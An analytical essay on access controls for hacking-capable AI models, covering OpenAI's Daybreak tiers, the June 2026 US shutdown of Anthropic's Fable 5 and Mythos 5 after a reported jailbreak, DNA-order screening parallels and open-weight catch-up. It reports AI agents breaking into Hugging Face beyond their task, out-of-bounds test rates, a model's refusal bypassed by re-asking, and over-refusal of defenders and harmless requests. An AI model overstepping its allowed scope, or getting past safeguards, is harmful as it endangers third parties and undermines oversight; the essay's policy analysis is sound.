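Trusted Access now operates under the name Daybreak, OpenAI's line of security products. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. They also need a physical security key, a small device used at login, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. In August, OpenAI announced that individuals would need keys from 1 September, but it later gave existing users until 1 October.

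To apply, an organisation describes its security work and its planned use of the model, and names the account it will use. One of its administrators has to submit the application. Paying for OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval.

In April OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it would automate the checks over time. An identity document and a security key fit that promise. But by late November OpenAI was also weighing the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Two reviewers could easily disagree about that last point, and a small clinic might do worse on it than a security company.

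The access levels at the end of November were:

| Level | Who can get it | Intended work | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Writing secure code, reviewing and patching it | Normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking patches | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
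| Daybreak Red | Businesses only, apart from some exceptions | Authorised simulated attacks and advanced vulnerability research | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a separate approval | The same kind of work | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Individuals with Blue approval still get the normal safeguards on Astra, though OpenAI says it is working to change that. The reduced refusals are also off by default. An administrator must enable them for particular staff or projects, and the user must then select them. This limits the damage if someone takes over an approved account that mostly does ordinary work.

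### One request, different answers

In May OpenAI published its models' replies to the same requests at different access levels. The first request was for a working exploit, with documentation, for a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used web programming toolkit. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 either stopped the chat as a possible security risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For an approved defender, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. Defenders need such exploits to confirm that a patch works.

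The second request was to run the exploit against a live system at a named internet address. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the approved defender, and offered to help find other ways to check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and tested it successfully on the practice server.

The second request, as published, contained an address but no evidence of who owned it. OpenAI relies on its approval of the customer and the customer's promise to attack only systems it has permission to test. A professional tester could send the same request about a system outside her contract.

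OpenAI chose those examples to illustrate its policy, but it published a broader measurement in August. It gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how many they completed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
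| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference to these requests because it left GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals in place. It removed most of the screening that OpenAI's separate software applies to users' requests. Red customers got a model with different training. An impostor with Blue access would therefore have gained little help with the most dangerous work, and a genuine researcher who needed that help would have had to apply for Red.

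The test covers only advanced requests, so it does not show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It also measures whether a model did what it was asked, not whether the result was good. Still, the access rules had a measurable effect on what the models did, although OpenAI measured it itself.

Refusals slow defenders down. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Some blocks remain even after a customer is approved, and OpenAI asks customers to contact its support staff if these blocks affect clearly defensive work.

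### After approval

Automated monitors look for suspicious activity, and OpenAI says its safeguards still block approved defenders from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. Customers also agree not to resell access or build it into products for their own clients, and OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that.

Monitoring is harder for customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI does not keep their requests. In April the company warned that these customers might face limits on its most permissive models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, they must set up an extra system that OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. By default, all customers of that model must connect from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

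Screening customers does not prevent the model from attacking the wrong target. In July, agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a hard task in an environment with other services that are easy to break into but out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to Riley. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. The improvement is large, but a customer's network will contain opportunities to go out of bounds that OpenAI did not anticipate.

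The April announcement set a target of "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams, the only enrolment figures published in these announcements. Neither the August announcement nor the late November access guide gives the number of approved users. Users can lose access if they drop the required security settings, and must reapply to regain it.

By the end of August, OpenAI had also withdrawn access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited the account holders to reapply, but did not say how many were affected or what the fault was. If OpenAI had approved people without proper checks, some of them may have had access to a model with reduced refusals for weeks. The fault could equally have been a harmless error in the records.

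The August announcement and the access guide also contain neither a count of misuse by verified users nor a statement that there was none. By the rule of three, even a reported zero would be compatible with about three misusers, however many people had enrolled, and with more if the monitors missed some. OpenAI could make a misuse count much more useful by publishing how often its monitors catch staff who deliberately break the rules as a test.

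### Broad access or a short list

OpenAI defends open enrolment mainly on grounds of fairness. In April it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Published criteria let a volunteer who maintains a small program apply on the same terms as a bank, whereas a company that picks its own members will tend to think first of large organisations it knows. OpenAI also argues that because software is everywhere, the ability to defend it should not be concentrated in a few hands.

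OpenAI also argues that defenders need access quickly, because other companies will soon offer capable models, including some that anyone can download. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the time before that happens "a defender's window". On this view, a hospital loses part of that window while it waits for approval. But a hospital without security staff gains little from the right to apply. OpenAI has at least recognised this problem, and in September its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services.

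One argument for a small group is that the company has to trust fewer people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in 500 is an attacker and the checks stop 90% of attackers. On average, two attackers would get in among 10,000 applicants, and 0.04 among 200. A hand-picked group should be safer still, because an attacker can't apply and would have to hack a member or work for one. Identity checks, like the FBI's checks on laboratory staff, are weakest against someone with a clean record, but a verified identity makes an attacker easier to find afterwards.

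A short list of users can also protect many people, as Glasswing's did by including software vendors. Because Glasswing has a backlog of unpatched flaws, having thousands more people search for flaws would help only if they also fixed what they found.

The choice depends mostly on how much better the restricted model is than the models attackers can already get. If they can download something nearly as good, the two who get in gain little, and shutting out thousands of defenders does more harm. If the restricted model is far better, those two attackers could do serious damage before anyone stopped them.

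OpenAI and Anthropic have both arrived at open enrolment for moderate abilities and a short list for the strongest, which seems to be the sensible arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's emphasis on verifying users with Anthropic's approach. In August OpenAI offered both Blue and Red to approved individuals, but by late November it had stopped accepting applications for Red from individuals and limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. Anthropic moved the other way in October, when it opened Mythos models to applications and let individuals apply for its lowest tier.

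### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA have faced the same decision for much longer. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. They supply ordinary medical research, but scientists have also used made-to-order DNA to rebuild dangerous viruses, including polio and the 1918 flu.

DNA synthesis companies that screen orders usually start by comparing the requested sequence with lists of regulated pathogens. If the sequence raises concern, they check whether the customer is legitimate. OpenAI checks the customer first, then relaxes its screening of requests from approved users.

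In the United States this screening has been largely voluntary. The main standards come from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, and ISO, the international standards body. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis published in April 2026, points out that these standards have no legal force and that many companies do not follow them. A customer refused by a careful company can take the order to a less careful one, possibly in another country. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, so they don't need an outside seller.

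Stricter rules also have drawbacks. A government could require a licence to buy DNA, but according to the analysis, this would severely restrict the market. If a company flagged weaker resemblances to dangerous sequences, it would also flag more harmless orders and need more staff to check them.

### Tests by purchase

Outsiders have tested this screening by placing orders, and the sellers' checks failed. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed how easily someone could order gene fragments of the 1918 flu virus. Building a working virus from such fragments takes considerable skill.

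A successful purchase proves a gap exists. To estimate how often risky orders get through, testers must report how many companies they approached and how many refused. The result would also depend on who placed the order, since a company might reasonably trust a known university more than a stranger.

US rules have since begun to put pressure on buyers. The legal analysis cites Executive Order 14292, the May 2025 order that also led to the suspension of gain-of-function research, as an example of regulating users to give sellers a reason to screen. If federally funded scientists may buy only from companies that screen, other companies lose their business. By mid-November 2026, NIH had issued guidance on a policy about screening DNA orders. These changes came after the 2024 test, but that does not necessarily mean the test caused them. Customers without federal money could still buy from companies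 that don't screen.

### How outsiders could test AI access

The journalist and the MIT researchers ran their tests without seeing any company's internal records, and AI access programmes could be tested in the same way. If the police and OpenAI or Anthropic agreed, testers could apply under invented identities, immediately give up any access they received, and publish their success rate but not their method. The staff who review applications should not know when a test is under way.

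The testers should also include real defenders, such as small hospitals and volunteer programmers, to measure how often the checks wrongly reject people. Wrongful rejections matter because OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. In August the company allowed no retries or appeals, though by November some applicants could try again.

After being approved, a tester could also ask the model to attack a system that she owns but has not declared, and record whether monitoring detects it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testing bodies in the United States and Britain in April to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The same bodies could test the enrolment process, and repeat the test whenever a company changes its checks. A sudden rise in the number of false applicants approved might then reveal a fault like the one OpenAI corrected by the end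 of August.

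## The June 2026 order that shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own rules for who could use their strongest models, but on 12 June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's. It barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

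### From launch to shutdown

The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

Access to Mythos then caused a new dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company quickly when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls.

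On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Like their later versions, the two were one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The Reuters reporter Freifeld quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

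Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, meaning a way past a model's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

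An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but no details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Officials describe a longer negotiation. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, wrote on Saturday that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic did not deploy a fix until more than two weeks later, so the only way to comply within 90 minutes on Friday afternoon was to withdraw the model.

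### How the order worked

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

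The letter also covered people inside the United States, because the law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A French engineer at Anthropic's headquarters therefore needed a licence, as a customer in Paris did, unless the engineer was a permanent US resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

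Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he relied on covers only certain countries, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He also did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Customers get answers to their requests but never receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers needed to run a copy. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on the answers. It doubts this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule exempts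 compiled software even though people can reverse engineer it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal position more plausible. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. On that reading the government could control dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, it would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them.

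No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, sued the government on 23 June, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. The Dutch courts similarly left open Fouchier's question about publishing the H5N1 research, because he already had his licence.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

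The government thought the jailbreak let people reach Mythos's hacking abilities through the public model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, had also written code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

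Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing unusual out of Fable 5. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have got with the same technique, which officials deciding within a day could not know either. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined both the original and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were probably not the weak point that officials feared. The government has not published its own assessment.

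Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The news site Semafor reported that they suspected this, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak.

### The case for the order

Supporters of the order can point out that two months earlier, Anthropic itself doubted whether any safeguards were strong enough for such a model. If safeguards were now the main barrier between the public and Mythos's hacking abilities, a way past them within three days of launch was a reason for alarm. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

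A mistaken shutdown is also easier to reverse than a mistaken release. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls, but nobody can recall an exploit that an attacker has already built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials saw a 2% chance of the jailbreak leading to a $50 billion attack before Anthropic could fix it. The expected loss would be

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion

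so a shutdown that prevented the attack and cost less than $1 billion would be worthwhile, even though the alarm would be false 98 times in 100. The jailbreak's turning out to be minor therefore doesn't prove the decision wrong. But the argument depends entirely on the 2%, and officials have not published any estimate or the evidence behind one.

Someone also has to be able to overrule a company that profits from a release and judges its own safeguards. Officials told Politico that the order was a last resort (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that this order did not come through a transparent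 process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The security leaders' appeal

On Sunday 14 June more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday nearly 150 had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, and the signatories included people from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Sophos.

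Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) summarises cyber leaders' argument that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, because the problem Amazon had found also existed in other leading models. Attackers could use those models or ignore the law. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, similarly told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not."

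The argument is weaker than it looks for Fable 5, because if other public models could do the same work, defenders could switch to them too. Few defenders are likely to have relied on Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, since its safeguards were also designed to block such requests.

The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to Glasswing partners specifically for defensive work. But those partners may still have been able to use Mythos Preview instead, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

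The order was also poorly suited to the risk from a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use as easily as a foreign one. As written, it would have cut off British hospitals, which the British MP Al Carns said had been using Fable 5, but not American criminals. It stopped domestic attackers only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A ban on foreigners makes more sense as a way to keep foreign spies from copying the model, though Anthropic already blocked access from China.

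Some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, while Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos. That explains why the order applied only to Anthropic, but is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report.

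Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also discourage AI developers from being open with the government. A company that has seen a rival lose its newest products over one reported jailbreak has a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks of its own models, much as scientists who fear punishment may hesitate to report laboratory mistakes.

### How access returned

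Like the research pauses of 2014 and 2025, the order had no end date. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick under what conditions he would lift the requirement. Their letter contains twelve questions, including whether other models had the same capability and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

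Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026) reports that the list included major US companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

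On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, a continuing problem for users that Anthropic has not quantified.

Anthropic also promised to:

- give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
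- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, officials and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same questions on 12 June. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure, so someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

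### Washington's continuing role

For a few days in late June, the government directly decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. Its role has been less formal since then. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

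The shutdown gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not volunteer. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the June letter had not gone through interagency review, because such letters don't require it. Licence applications, by contrast, normally also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

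This arrangement is quicker and more flexible than the Select Agent Program, but it gives companies no published standard to meet and no set procedure for getting a shutdown lifted. The government also regularly takes part in one of Anthropic's own decisions, reviewing applications for Specialized Access with the company.

### What anyone can measure

| Effect | What is public | What nobody appears to have published |
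|---|---|---|
| Days without service | Fable 5: 18 full days. Mythos 5: 14 days until the government approved the first organisations | When each of the other Mythos 5 partners regained access |
| Users affected | Anthropic's description of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" | How many people had used Fable 5, and how many organisations lost Mythos 5 |
| Defensive work interrupted | Complaints from security leaders | How many scans or patches the shutdown delayed |
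| Attackers held back | Suspicions about a China-linked group | Whether any attacker used the jailbreak or gave up because of the shutdown |

"Hundreds of millions" probably describes how many people could have used Fable 5, since it had been available for only three days.

Anthropic's open-source scanning gives a rough idea of how much work the shutdown interrupted. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, and Garrity saw 26,153 candidates on Anthropic's dashboard in early September. If both figures count the same thing, the total grew by about 3,100 over the summer, compared with 11,813 in the following two months. The 18-day shutdown may have contributed to the slow summer but can't explain most of it. Maintainers had a long backlog of unpatched flaws, so a short break in finding new ones probably delayed few repairs.

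The most important gap in the evidence is the order's effect on attackers, because the order was meant to stop them. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little, since they could get the same results from Kimi K2.7, which a US order to Anthropic does not affect. Anthropic could have searched its records for Amazon's technique and published the number of accounts that had used it before the shutdown. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so on 12 June it should have had records of nearly everything users had asked since the launch.

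## Where AI models differ from pathogens

The June order cut off all users' access to two AI models within hours. No government could do that with a pathogen, because it would first have to find every freezer that held a sample. Some biosecurity rules make sense only for living material, while others address problems that AI companies also face.

### A vial and an account

A scientist approved to work on plague has the bacteria in her lab. She can grow more, and no inventory will show it if she takes a trace home. A customer of a hosted AI model has only an account, and the company can log and stop its use.

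The biosecurity lesson that overseers should keep checking people after approving them applies even more strongly to AI, because an AI company's logs contain the work itself. Laboratories struggle with such checks because a record of who opened the freezer doesn't show what they did next. Logs help only if someone reads them, though, and the intruders who used Mythos Preview for its first two weeks seem to have gone unnoticed. The company also can't recall an exploit that a customer has already saved.

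The advantage disappears if the weights get out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after publication, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past this by asking again.

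Possession controls like those of the Select Agent Program work better for protecting a model's weights than for overseeing its customers. A company can keep the weights in a few places and give few employees access, so physical barriers and repeated staff checks make sense. Customers never have access to the weights, so monitoring their use of the model probably matters more than a background check.

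The Beijing company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before the planned release of the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Biologists similarly work with weakened strains. But anyone can modify a published model, so someone may be able to train the ability back in. An outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro before and after such retraining would show how much protection the change gives.

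Pathogens are also difficult to use, which limits misuse even without regulation. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a post by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, points out that someone who wants to cause biological harm has to get materials and equipment and make the procedures work in a laboratory. By contrast, a hacking model can find a flaw, write the exploit and run it entirely on computers.

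Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* adds that this barrier is partly moral. Many virus researchers know how to make a bioweapon, but they also learn a code of ethics during their years of training. AI gives similar advice to people without that training. The essay predicts that safeguards will eventually fail because of smaller, cheaper open models, including some that run on people's own computers.

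Biosecurity's record of few incidents may be a poor guide for AI companies, because nobody knows how much of it came from the rules and how much from the difficulty of working with pathogens. An AI company can copy the rules, but that does not make its models as difficult to misuse.

### How long a model stays scarce

Anthrax is as dangerous now as it was when the CDC first regulated its shipment in 1997, but a restricted AI model's advantage over other models shrinks as those models improve.

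In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found the model more capable than its predecessors, with the clearest gains in multi-step attacks. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

OpenAI nearly caught up within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compared a newer version of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which had also appeared in April. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With samples this small, two equally good models would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. Mythos Preview had a clearer lead on Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that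 no model had finished before, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards, so a defender who wants to know when attackers will have the same abilities without them has to look at open-weight models. In July AISI compared two open-weight models with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, and typically stalled after step 11. AISI treats the simulated network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

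Taken together, these results put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has its own index of hacking ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the later GLM-5.3 within that range. Adding each estimate to Mythos Preview's launch date of 7 April gives a rough date for an open-weight match:

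| Estimate | Delay | Expected match with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |

AISI warned against relying on such projections, because Mythos Preview was an unusually big jump and open-weight developers might take longer to repeat it. On 23 July, AISI and the US Commerce Department's testing centre published a joint assessment that supports this caution. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. One of the tests, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a complete exploit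 from a known vulnerability, which is close to the skill that set Mythos Preview apart.

By November the gap looked smaller. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026), a report from Kyrgyzstan, says a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind the cyber model that OpenAI reserves for approved users in a network hacking test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. If the result holds up, an open-weight model probably reached Mythos Preview's level about seven months after Mythos Preview launched. The evidence is indirect because the test compared DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's rather than Anthropic's, and one set of tasks can overstate a model's ability.

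On 2 June Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. This was too cautious about OpenAI, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview before then. DeepSeek may have reached this class about a month before the forecast period began. Two companies are not "many", so that part of the prediction remains open until June 2027.

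The leading closed models have moved well beyond Mythos Preview. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. AISI spent five months building the network, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned the safeguards off, so the public can't just buy this performance. But the same delay of 4 to 7 months would put it in open-weight models between March and June 2027.

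AISI also measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, counted in the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. By February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model with a lead of m months can handle tasks

2^(m / 4.7)

times as long as its pursuers can. A four-month lead gives a factor of about 1.8 and a seven-month lead about 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend, so their real lead was larger, at least for a while.

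Lawfare argues that it is already too late to contain offensive AI, because open-weight models are now extremely useful for many kinds of attack. Its example is Kimi 2.5, which appeared in late January 2026 and did well on structured hacking tasks compared with closed models only a month or two older. The same evaluation found Kimi 2.5 weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April. Defenders did get a head start with those abilities and used it mostly to find flaws. By November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them.

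Because other models catch up so quickly, the case for a permanent list like the one for select agents is weaker. Every entry on a list of restricted models would need an expiry date, and to renew an entry, the list's keepers would have to show that attackers still can't get anything as good.

### What attackers did meanwhile

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers took software that security testers had written to steer AI agents through simulated attacks, and ran it with cheap open models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed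 groups use it.

The tools made attackers faster and more thorough, and they cost little to run. But according to the NCSC, they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. They also generated a lot of conspicuous network activity, which made them easy to detect, though future versions may be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had sounded less sure that attacks were rising. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials expected a surge because AI was uncovering so many flaws. Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. But experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting the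 newly discovered flaws.

The NCSC described attackers using open models and resold access against familiar weaknesses. Project Glasswing restricted a model whose special strength was finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses, so even a perfect restriction would not have stopped these attacks. The November figures therefore don't show that restricted access failed.

The figures aren't evidence that restriction worked either. Attackers who can't get Mythos will use something weaker, but so will attackers who don't need it. A forgotten password or an unpatched server is enough for most break-ins, and a cheap model can find those. In its July figures, AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model did not get as far.

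When a company verifies a customer, it learns who opened the account, but a reseller can let someone else use it. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and complete AI hacking services. A criminal who buys such a service doesn't need an account, because the seller deals with the company for him, so an identity check would never reach him. Larry Wayne Harris, by contrast, needed a false letterhead to get plague bacteria by post.

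Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some people have argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and caused no catastrophe after its general release. They suggest that perhaps nothing terrible would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview the same way.

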